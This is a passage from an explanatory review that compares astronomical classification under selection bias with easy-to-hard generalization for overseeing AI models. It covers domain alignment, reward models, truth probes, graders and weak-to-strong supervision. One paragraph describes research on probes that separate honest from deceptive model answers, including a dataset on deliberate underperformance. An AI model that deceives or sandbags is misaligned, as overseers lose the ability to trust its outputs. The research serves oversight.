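| Simulated, with noise | Domain-adversarial | 87% | 79% |
| Real photographs | Ordinary | 92% | 50% |
| Real photographs | MMD | 94% | 53% |
| Real photographs | MMD, starting from a network trained in the noise test | 83% | 69% |

The network found 8% of the mergers in the noisy images after ordinary training and 81% after domain-adversarial training. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network suggest why alignment helps. After ordinary training, the network relied on a galaxy's faint outskirts in clean images and on the noise in noisy ones. After training with MMD, it relied on the galaxy's bright centre, which is visible in both.

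On the real photographs, neither alignment method did much better than guessing until the researchers started from an already adapted network. They had only 44 simulated mergers and 310 real ones, which they rotated and rescaled to make 3,000 of each. The simulated mergers also looked quite different from the real ones.

In both tests, mergers made up the same share of the source and target sets, which favoured alignment. In the noise test, the shares matched because both sets used the same galaxies. For the photographs, the researchers used the labels to build a target set that was half mergers, which an astronomer with only unlabelled images could not do.

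Treyer, Ait-Ouahmed and colleagues (2025), in *The Domain Adaptation Problem in photometric redshift estimation*, applied the adversarial method to real images from several parts of the sky. Only one field had enough labels, about 155,000 after some trimming, and the others differed in noise, dust and atmospheric blurring. The team first tried ordinary training with a few labelled galaxies from a second field, DEEP2, added to the training set. The errors on labelled DEEP2 galaxies fell, but the network had learned to recognise the field, and it gave all the unlabelled DEEP2 galaxies redshifts within the range of those few labelled ones.

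Domain-adversarial training with 100,000 unlabelled DEEP2 galaxies brought the predicted mix of redshifts much closer to that of the labelled field. Treyer and colleagues count this as a success because they expect the mix to be the same everywhere, but the training pushes predictions towards that mix whether or not the individual redshifts are right. A test on about 1,600 DEEP2 galaxies, selected with a narrow filter as probably lying near redshift 1.47, gives better evidence. The adversarially trained network made far fewer large errors on these galaxies than the ordinary one.

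Some researchers who considered aligning features for supernova classification chose other methods. *Improved Photometric Classification of Supernovae using Deep Learning* (2018) describes a common feature space as the goal but instead adds some labelled target supernovae to the training set. Vilalta and colleagues left the features untransformed to avoid losing information. They used the source set only to estimate how complex a model should be, and got target labels through active learning. Autenrieth (2020), in *Domain Adaptation and Covariate Shift*, reviewed feature matching but classified supernovae using propensity-score groups, the approach that became StratLearn.

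### Why different class shares are a problem

The supernova data do not meet a condition that the galaxy tests met. In the reissued challenge data, Type Ia supernovae make up 51% of the confirmed objects and 22% of the unconfirmed ones. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, a classifier that uses only those features must label the same share $q$ of each set as Type Ia.

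In any set, the share labelled Type Ia equals the true share, minus the Type Ia objects missed, plus the false positives. The gap between the labelled share and the true share therefore cannot exceed the error rate, so

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; |0.51 - q| + |q - 0.22| \;\ge\; 0.29.$$

For any $q$, the two error rates must add up to at least 29 percentage points. A classifier that made no errors on the confirmed set would label 51% of the unconfirmed objects as Type Ia and misclassify at least 29% of all unconfirmed objects. Its purity could not exceed 22/51, or 43%. A classifier that never used the label Type Ia would misclassify only 22% of the unconfirmed objects.

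Imperfect alignment loosens this limit. If the shares labelled Type Ia can differ by 10 points between the sets, the errors must total at least 19 points. Better alignment can therefore make the results worse.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version for two classes:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}\big(p_S(y), p_T(y)\big) - d_{JS}\big(p_S(z), p_T(z)\big)\Big)^2,$$

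where $d_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It applies whenever the class shares differ by at least as much as the features do, even if each set has its own feature extractor. For perfectly aligned supernovae it gives a minimum of only 3.3 points, so the simple argument is much stronger in this case.

The researchers also tested domain-adversarial training on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, in which the digits occur in different proportions. Accuracy on the target set rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source set kept improving, so someone watching only that would have trained for too long.

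Equal class shares do not guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each input is a number. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 lies between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both sets correctly. A feature extractor could align the sets perfectly by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input, so that both fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But class 1 would then be the upper half of the source set and the lower half of the target set. Any classifier that is right about a point in one set would be wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates would add up to 100%, and alignment would have raised $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1.

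### Allowing for different class shares

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) accepts that plain alignment is fundamentally flawed when class shares differ. A better aim is to match the features within each class:

$$p_S(z \mid y) = p_T(z \mid y).$$

Type Ia supernovae should then look alike in both sets, as should the other types, but the overall distributions can differ.

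One way to do this is to estimate each class's share of the target set first. If Type Ia supernovae make up 22% of the target set, each labelled Type Ia gets a weight of 0.22/0.51 = 0.43 and each other labelled object a weight of 0.78/0.49 = 1.59. The weighted source set then has the same class proportions as the target set, so aligning the two no longer makes the 29 points of error unavoidable.

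A classifier's known error rates can provide an estimate of the target share. Suppose a program labels 90% of the real Type Ia supernovae in the source set as Type Ia, along with 10% of the other objects. If it labels 27.6% of the target set as Type Ia, the true share $\pi$ satisfies $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.276$, which gives 22%. This assumes that the program has the same rates on faint objects. If its rates there were 70% and 20%, it would label 31% of the target set as Type Ia, and the same calculation would give 26%. Even this wrong estimate would reduce the minimum total error from 29 points to about 4.

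The alternative is to align each class separately, using the model's own predictions in place of the missing target labels. If the model misclassifies many faint Type Ic supernovae as Type Ia, the alignment matches them to the wrong class and reinforces the error. Ćiprijanović and colleagues tried a milder version, with extra loss terms that pull each target image towards one of the source classes. In the noise test, these terms lowered the smaller network's accuracy on the target set from 79% to 74% with domain-adversarial training and left it at 77% with MMD.

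Witting (2023), in *Generalizability of Deep Domain Adaptation in case of Sample Selection Bias*, points out that alignment works only if the transformation that matches the features also matches the labels. This condition is plausible when the target set is a distorted copy of the source set, such as the same galaxies seen through more noise, but less so when selection has put different kinds of objects in the two sets, as in the supernova data.

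### Reward models

The same limit applies to the earlier example of an AI model that answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones correctly. An evaluator with perfectly aligned features must have error rates on easy and hard answers that add up to at least 50 percentage points. If it misjudges 5% of the easy answers, it must misjudge at least 45% of the hard ones, which is worse than the 40% error rate it would get by rejecting every hard answer.

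Difficulty is also useful evidence about whether an answer is correct, because answers to hard questions are more likely to be wrong. Some features matter only for hard questions, such as whether the fourteenth step of a proof follows from the third. A discriminator could use such a feature to recognise hard questions, so domain-adversarial training would tend to remove it.

Language models represent difficulty internally. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tracked a small language model for mathematics during reinforcement learning. When its activations better predicted how hard people found problems, the model also scored higher on a test, even after allowing for its general improvement over time. The relationship was reversed for difficulty ratings derived from language models. These correlations do not show that removing information about difficulty would make a model worse.

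Reward models trained on comparisons avoid part of the class-share problem. Alignment forces the average score to be the same for easy and hard questions, but a reward model only has to rank answers to the same question. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) tested this approach with a two-billion-parameter language model. The discriminator estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another.

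Their closest test to easy-to-hard generalization used student essays. The source set contained 20,000 scored fragments of 10 to 100 words, and the target set contained 15,000 unscored essays of 200 to 600 words. The correlation between the reward model's scores and human scores on full essays rose from 0.516 with ordinary training to 0.577 with alignment. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.857, so alignment closed 18% of the gap. A simpler method, which used no target data and also trained the model to generate the preferred fragments, reached 0.567 and ranked the essays slightly better than alignment did (0.562 against 0.556).

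Alignment did much better when the target set was a translation. For reward models trained on English preferences and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, it raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, matching reward models trained on labels in those languages. This fits Witting's point, since translation changes a text's form but mostly preserves its meaning, whereas judging a whole essay requires more than judging its parts.

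Wu and Choudhury also warn of a shortcut like the one in Zhao and colleagues' example. If the source task is to pick the one vegetable among fruits and the target task is to pick the one fruit among vegetables, a model might align fruits with vegetables and learn "not fruit" instead of "the odd one out". They suggest using more varied target data to prevent this.

### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Alignment can help a probe only if some probe works on both easy and hard statements, which is the condition that $\lambda^*$ be small. The evidence that such a probe exists is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common and concluded that the differences were irreconcilable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum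 Hypothesis* (2026) also found that some probes transferred badly, but a probe trained on all of its domains together did well on every one. A shared solution therefore existed for those domains, though finding it took labels from all of them.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied difficulty by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their arithmetic tasks used one, two or three operations, and their factual tasks ranged from locating one city to counting cities in two countries. Probes transferred significantly worse after only a few added steps. They were reliable mainly when the model had to recall facts, and failed when it had to compute and store intermediate results. Aligning the activations for hard statements with those for easy ones cannot add a clear signal of truth if the hard statements' activations don't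 already contain one.

*TruthPrInt* (2025) tested feature alignment directly, using it to detect when vision-language models describe objects that aren't in the image. The method finds the main directions of variation in the source and target activations separately, then projects both sets so that their distributions match. The detector remained effective on several new data sets and models, but these tests didn't move from easy cases to hard ones.

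*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) examined which information survives such a projection. It projected the activations of an eight-billion-parameter model onto the 100 directions along which they varied most in a role-playing data set. The projected activations still contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in three other data sets, including one on insider trading and one on deliberate underperformance. But the probes that did this were trained on labels from those three data sets, and an overseer would not have such labels for the hard cases.

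## Relying on a pretrained model to generalize from easy labels

Every method so far tries to make up for missing hard labels, but a large language model may not need many of them. During pretraining, before it is trained on labelled examples, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes university textbooks and worked solutions as well as children's science lessons. It may therefore have already learned much of what a hard question requires, and labels may mainly show it which task to do, such as giving the correct answer instead of a popular misconception. Easy examples might show this just as well as hard ones.

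Unlike a pretrained model, a supernova classifier trained from scratch can learn how a Type Ia differs from a Type Ic only from its labelled light curves, and most of those come from bright supernovae.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this idea on four collections of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (part of a larger set called MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). They used seven measures of hardness, though not every measure was available for every collection:

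- the school grade or education level of the question
- an expert's rating of its difficulty
- the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim
- the number of words in the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how little probability a group of smaller language models gave to the right answer

The last measure simulates an overseer weaker than the model. Questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another, but the main model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, did worse on harder questions by almost every measure.

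The researchers supplied labels in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe, like a truth probe, learns from the model's internal activations. QLoRA fine-tunes a small set of parameters added to the model. The linear probe and QLoRA used 160 examples each.

To compare easy labels with hard ones, Hase and colleagues defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

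$$\text{SGR} = \frac{A_{\text{easy}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}} - A_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy labels, hard labels or no labels. If a model gets 50% right without labels, 60% with hard labels and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 80%. The table gives the results for in-context learning, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
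|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 98% ± 36 |
| ARC, by kind of thinking | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

The paper's main result is that all six estimates lie between 70% and 100%. The evidence is strong for school science but much weaker elsewhere. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the estimates are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The intervals are narrower when the test includes questions of every difficulty, but that test is easier. With QLoRA, the SGR stayed in the same range on every collection except GSM8K, where it was lower.

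A high SGR also doesn't mean that the model is good at hard questions. Across all the MMLU questions, ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.8%. A model that recovered all of a gap that size would still be wrong more than 40% of the time. The hard-label score is also a weak upper bound, because the researchers had only 603 college questions and had to save most of them for testing. Several thousand hard labels might have taught the model more than 160 did.

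Easy labels can even be the better choice if hard ones are expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and found that spending the budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. They then added errors to the MMLU labels, always at twice the rate for hard questions. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, a linear probe trained on the easy labels did better on college questions than one trained on the hard labels. These error rates are plausible, since experts get about 90% of MMLU questions right and at most 72% on a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The results weaken the case for buying expert labels, at least when the experts make many mistakes.

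The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, in-context learning recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, since ten examples can hardly teach it college physics. Earlier studies, mostly of models that had learned much less in pretraining, had found weaker generalization from easy to hard. The examples might have helped just by showing the model how to format its answers. To check this, the researchers wrote trivial questions in the right format for MMLU and StrategyQA. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format was not the whole explanation. They did not run this check on GSM8K, where examples raised overall accuracy the most, from 4.8% to 56.2%.

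They also suggest that easy examples might lead the model to rely on an internal representation of truth that doesn't depend on difficulty. The mixed results from truth probes make this less certain.

The paper describes two limitations. First, the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining text, so the model may have remembered some hard answers instead of working them out. The paper recommends using private test questions, or questions written after the pretraining text was collected. Second, the experiments had to use questions that people can answer reliably so that the results could be scored, and the findings may not hold for unsolved scientific questions.

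### Why grading may generalize better than answering

Sun and colleagues looked for a stronger effect by training a grader on easy problems. They expected grading to generalize better than answering because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A level 5 competition problem may require an idea that never comes up at levels 1 to 3, but many steps in a written solution are ordinary algebra. A grader that can judge those steps may be able to follow a solution it could not have produced.

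*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports part of this argument with a theorem about reward models that compute their scores from the probabilities a language model gives to answers. Such a reward model can learn to score correct answers above incorrect ones even if the language model becomes only slightly more likely to produce correct answers. Learning to grade therefore need not involve learning to answer, but the theorem does not show that a grader trained on easy problems will work on hard ones.

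Sun and colleagues trained their graders to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct, that the final answer is correct, or both. They used the graders in two ways. The first, reranking, leaves the answering model unchanged:

1. Sample many solutions to the same problem.
2. Give each solution a score $r_i$, the product of its estimated step probabilities.
3. Add up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total:

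$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i.$$

In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the task is to find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The wrong answer, 36 metres, came up 139 times and the right answer, 10 metres, came up 99 times, so a simple majority vote would have chosen 36. The scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, because the grader gave low probabilities to steps that confused hours with seconds.

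The grader's second use is as the reward model in reinforcement learning. Training can include hard problems with no known answers, because the grader needs only the problem and a proposed solution.

### Results on competition mathematics

The researchers tested both uses on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from all five levels. Their 34-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate solutions at levels 1 to 3, got 24.8% right with one attempt per problem. A majority vote over 256 attempts raised this to 46.0%, almost the same as the 46.4% for a model trained on all levels. Reranking 1,024 attempts with a grader trained on easy problems reached 52.5%, though some of that gain may come from the larger number of attempts. Reranking beat majority voting by more on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the best evidence in the study that the grader generalized.

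The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, easy solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Imitation, solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Easy imitation, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Easy imitation, then reinforcement learning on problems from all levels with the easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

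The 34.0% was higher than the previous best result, 33.0%, from a model trained on all levels. However, almost all the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems. Judging by the percentages, MATH500 has about 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so the full method solved 23 more easy problems than imitation alone but only 3 more hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

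The hard labels also did not help this model. It scored slightly lower on hard problems when trained to imitate solutions from all levels than when trained to imitate only easy ones. Either the easy labels were already enough, or the model was too weak to learn much from the hard ones.

Graders trained on easy problems also helped with programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model and a grader on introductory exercises. The model's programs passed every test on 6.0% of interview-level problems with one attempt, and on 10.7% when the grader chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the rate rose from 1% to 3%, only two more problems out of 100.

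People supplied less of the supervision than the phrase "human labels on easy problems" suggests. The original MATH solutions skip steps, so Sun and colleagues trained on solutions written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT. People judged the individual steps in the data used for the 52.5% result, but the step labels used for the 34.0% result were estimated automatically. They also caution that they tested particular model sizes and a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

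### Reinforcement learning on easy or checkable tasks

These are early results from weak models. By 2026, a model with only four billion parameters scored 71.6% on MATH500 before any reinforcement learning (Yin, Fu and colleagues, *Where and What to Reward?*, 2026). Later studies can therefore test whether easy-to-hard generalization holds for models that start out much more capable.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), a direct follow-up, supports the earlier findings. It trained models on 802 simple instances of multi-step tasks, such as planning problems with few steps, and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the harder instances, and reinforcement learning worked best. But the same models showed little or no improvement when the procedure appeared in a different representation,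 unless the researchers designed the training data to encourage that transfer.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) disputes the optimistic view, finding that generalization declines as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems widens. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used feedback from a teacher model to train models on either grade-school problems or extremely hard ones. Both groups generally did worse than models trained on a broad mix. Although the labels didn't come from people, the result suggests that some variety in difficulty is useful even when most of the training problems are easy.

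Yin and colleagues studied whether training on problems with checkable answers transfers to conversation, where no program can check the reply. They trained one copy of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and another on 5,000 chat prompts, scoring replies with a reward model trained on human preferences.

| Test | Before training | Trained on checked mathematics | Trained on chat with a reward model |
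|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The first two rows fit the idea that training brings out abilities the model already has. Chat training improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model had no reference answers. Mathematics training also raised programming scores by 24 points, with almost no programming prompts. Training on 1,000 prompts was enough to produce most of the gain on checkable tasks.

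On the conversation tests, mathematics training fell well short of chat training. Hase and colleagues' formula, with chat training in place of hard labels, gives mathematics training an SGR of 45% on one test and 71% on the other. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, got nearly the same conversation scores. Yin and colleagues explain that checking a final answer doesn't reward the qualities these tests measure. Another language model judged the conversation tests, so the scores don't directly measure what people prefer.

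Reinforcement learning also has trouble with problems that a model almost never solves, even when the answers are known. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 99% chance that eight attempts will earn no reward. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) addresses this by rewriting hard problems in easier forms and increasing the difficulty as the model improves. It is for hard problems whose answers are known, whereas Sun and colleagues' method is for problems without known answers.

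### Graders on harder and less checkable problems

Evidence on graders is more mixed than Sun and colleagues' reranking results suggest. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether graders can find the wrong step in a solution, found that specialised step graders struggled to generalize to harder mathematics and usually did worse than general language models prompted to criticise the solution. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that Skywork-PRM-7B, a widely used grader, scored 70.8 on this test's grade-school problems, 53.6 on MATH, and only 22.9 and 21.0 on two sets of olympiad-level problems. That paper's own grader, trained only on MATH, beat a Skywork grader of similar size on both olympiad-level sets, which the paper interprets as generalization from easier to harder problems.

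Both sets of results can be true because reranking is easier for a grader. The grader only needs to give correct answers higher total scores than wrong ones across hundreds of attempts, which lets many individual mistakes cancel out. They can't cancel out this way when the grader has to find the wrong step in a single solution. ProcessBench's labels may also be less accurate for the hardest problems, where the human experts found errors harder to locate.

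In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems whose answers a simple program cannot check, for example because the same equation can be written in many ways. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on such problems without reference answers, using a language model to grade its solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions.

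| Grader during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| The same 1.7-billion-parameter model | 38.8% |
| The same model, after training as a grader | 37.8% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model | 41.9% |
| The 32-billion-parameter model, after training on the smaller model's solutions | 43.4% |
| The 32-billion-parameter model, after training on other models' solutions | 40.4–41.1% |

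For comparison, training on easily checked problems with a rule-based checker reached 39.6%. Training on hard-to-check problems therefore gave better results, even though the grader was a large model with no extra training for grading. This supports relying on a grader's existing knowledge, but it doesn't test generalization from easy labels, because the graders that did receive extra training learned from hard-to-check problems labeled by an even larger model.

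The study also identifies two conditions that may be hard to meet. First, training a grader helped only when the grader was much larger than the model it graded, and developers have no stronger grader for their most capable model. Sun and colleagues, however, improved a 34-billion-parameter model through reranking with a 7-billion-parameter grader. Second, the grader must train on solutions from the model it will grade. Training on other models' solutions made it more accurate on those solutions but slightly worse for its actual purpose. A grader trained on easy problems may therefore have to handle an unfamiliar style of answer as well as harder questions.

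*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related point about research tasks that people find hard to judge. It argues that good performance on a substitute training task carries over to the real task only if the two are closely tied and stay so when the model moves from training to use.

### Pretrained models of light curves

Astronomers have begun to pretrain models too. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) describes models that learn from light curves without labels, by filling in hidden measurements or predicting the next one. The models also receive the time and uncertainty of each measurement. Astronomers can then fine-tune them on a small labelled set. One such model, Astromer, was pretrained on 1.5 million single-filter light curves. According to *Astromer 2* (2025), it classified objects better than models trained directly on labelled light curves.

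Pretraining reduced the need for labels in AION-1, a larger model that combines images, spectra and other data. *AION-1* (2025) reports at least 80% accuracy in classifying galaxy shapes with between 100 and 1,000 labels, while models trained from scratch stayed below 70%. Those models needed about ten times as many labels to approach AION-1's performance.

These results show that pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, but not that it corrects for having labels only for bright objects. The AION-1 comparison used a smaller training set but kept the same test set. Astronomers could test generalization from bright to faint objects by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the confirmed supernovae, testing it on the unconfirmed ones, and comparing it with the same model fine-tuned on a random sample.

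Classifiers trained from scratch provide a baseline. Autenrieth and colleagues' uncorrected classifier had an AUC of 0.902, against 0.972 with a representative training set. Measured by AUC instead of accuracy, with 0.5 as the score for having no labels, it recovered 85% of the gap. In Carrick and colleagues' 4MOST simulations, where the labelled supernovae were brighter, classifiers recovered only about 10% to 44%, depending on the algorithm. The 85% is easier to reach than the similar figures in many of Hase and colleagues' results, because a classifier with no labels and no pretraining can only guess. Everything it learns from the bright labels therefore counts as recovery, whereas a language model's score without labels already includes what it learned in pretraining.

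Pretraining could help with faint supernovae because it can use their many unlabelled light curves. A model could learn what noise and missing measurements do to a light curve before it is trained on any confirmed types. However, astronomy's pretrained models are still small. The second version of Astromer has 5.4 million parameters, according to *StarEmbed* (2025), while the smallest Llama 2 model that Hase and colleagues tested has 7 billion. Each of Astromer's training light curves also records brightness through only one filter, so it contains no information about colour, which helps separate supernova types.

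What the pretraining data contains may matter more than how much of it there is. The text used to pretrain a language model often contains answers to hard questions, because textbooks explain college physics and people publish solutions to competition problems. Light curves, by contrast, don't include the type of supernova. Astronomers can add that information by training a model on light curves matched with spectra, but the supernovae with spectra are again mostly the bright ones. Language models face the same limit on questions that nobody has answered, because their pretraining text may contain useful facts and methods but cannot contain the answers.

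## Training on imperfect labels for the hard cases themselves

A model trained only on easy labels gets no feedback on hard cases, so nothing corrects it if easy-to-hard generalization fails. The alternative is to train on the hard cases too, using imperfect labels. By the formula used earlier for expert labels, 1,000 labels that are each right 70% of the time are worth about 160 perfect ones. But the formula holds only if errors are random, and people's errors on hard cases often follow a pattern that a model can learn.

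### Diffusion maps

The mildest version uses the hard cases with no labels at all. Richards and colleagues' supernova program learned its features from every light curve, confirmed or not, and then learned the types from the confirmed ones. It was the only entry in the 2010 challenge to work this way. Its main tool is the diffusion map, which describes each object by how it connects to all the others:

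1. Fit a smooth curve to each supernova's brightness in each filter, scale the curves to a common height, and line them up at their peaks.
2. Compute a distance $s_{ij}$ between every two supernovae from the differences between their curves.
3. Imagine a random walk that usually steps between similar supernovae, with probabilities
$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{-s_{ij}/\epsilon}}{\sum_k e^{-s_{ik}/\epsilon}},$$
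where a smaller $\epsilon$ makes long steps rarer.
4. Compute the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of these probabilities. A supernova's entries in them, multiplied by the eigenvalues, are its new coordinates. The researchers kept 120.
5. Train a random forest on the coordinates of the confirmed supernovae and apply it to the rest.

Two supernovae get similar coordinates if many short paths connect them, even if their light curves differ. A nearby Type Ia may look quite different from a distant one, but Type Ia supernovae at distances in between can link them. The unconfirmed supernovae provide most of these links.

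The map did not remove the selection bias, because the forest still learned its boundaries from bright supernovae. Purity and efficiency were still only 50% on the unconfirmed supernovae. In the two most useful coordinates, Type Ia supernovae were separate from Types Ib and Ic among the confirmed objects but not in the full set.

Richards and colleagues got more out of the unlabelled data by adding redshift to the map, increasing the distance between any two supernovae whose redshifts clearly differed. With the same biased training set, efficiency rose to 90%, purity to 54%, and the figure of merit from 0.126 to 0.249. Giving redshift to the forest as an extra input raised the figure of merit only to 0.131. The forest can learn the effects of redshift only from confirmed supernovae, which cover too little of the redshift range, whereas the map uses the redshifts of all the supernovae, including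 unconfirmed ones.

### Self-training

Self-training goes further by giving the hard cases labels, which the model guesses itself:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Use it to predict labels for the unlabelled cases.
3. Add the most confident predictions to the training set as if they were true labels.
4. Retrain and repeat.

If a model's confident prediction is wrong, retraining on it reinforces the error. In Richards, Starr and colleagues' test on variable stars, adding confident predictions to the training set increased the error rate.

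Gradual self-training tries to avoid this by starting with cases only slightly harder than the labelled ones. Suppose astronomers classify supernovae by a colour index. At redshift 0.1, where they have labels, the index is 0 for Type Ia and 1 for Type Ic, so the model puts the boundary at 0.5. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in redshift adds 0.2 to both values. At redshift 0.6 the values are 1 and 2, so the original boundary classifies every supernova as Type Ic, and training on those predictions would reinforce the error.

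The gradual version first labels the supernovae at redshift 0.2. The two types have values of 0.2 and 1.2 there, so the old boundary still separates them, and retraining moves it to 0.7. After four more rounds the boundary is at 1.5, which separates the types at redshift 0.6.

This works only if there are enough cases at every stage. If the nearest unlabelled supernovae were at redshift 0.4, with values of 0.6 and 1.6, the first round would fail. Real types also overlap, so errors accumulate. If each of five rounds corrupts 3% of the labels that would otherwise be right, 14% are wrong by the end.

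An AI developer could work through the MATH problems in the same way, labelling level 4 before level 5. Hase and colleagues found that a question that is hard by one measure is often easy by another, so the steps would be less orderly than steps in redshift.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Imperfect labels can also come from a less capable supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model can outperform the supervisor that labelled its training data. They used small language models in place of human supervisors and proceeded as follows:

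1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label a new set of examples.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to show what it could achieve.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which resembles Hase and colleagues' SGR but starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead of the accuracy without labels:

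$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were answering yes-or-no language questions from 22 datasets, solving chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

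| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Bootstrapping: clear gains, especially for large students |
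| Human preferences | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations: 10 to 20 points more |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels bring out knowledge the model already has, which is similar to how Hase and colleagues explain easy-to-hard generalization. Other researchers point to training examples that combine easy and hard features.

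The poor result on human preference data matters most for oversight because developers train reward models on such data. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that exceed human ability.

Bootstrapping resembles gradual self-training, but each step increases model size instead of difficulty. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. This helped in chess, where students learned well from supervisors close to their own size, but it helped little on the language questions and not at all on preferences.

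The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor. It combines two cross-entropy terms:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability at 70% and the student at 10%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 70%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is halfway between 70% and 0%, or 35%, so the student can go on answering "no".

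The cutoff for rounding puts half of each batch on each side, which suited tasks with roughly equal numbers of yes and no answers. Fewer than a quarter of the unconfirmed supernovae are Type Ia, so the cutoff would have to split each batch according to the true share, which astronomers would first have to estimate. The loss also slightly worsened results when the student was not much larger than its supervisor.

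### Copying the supervisor's errors

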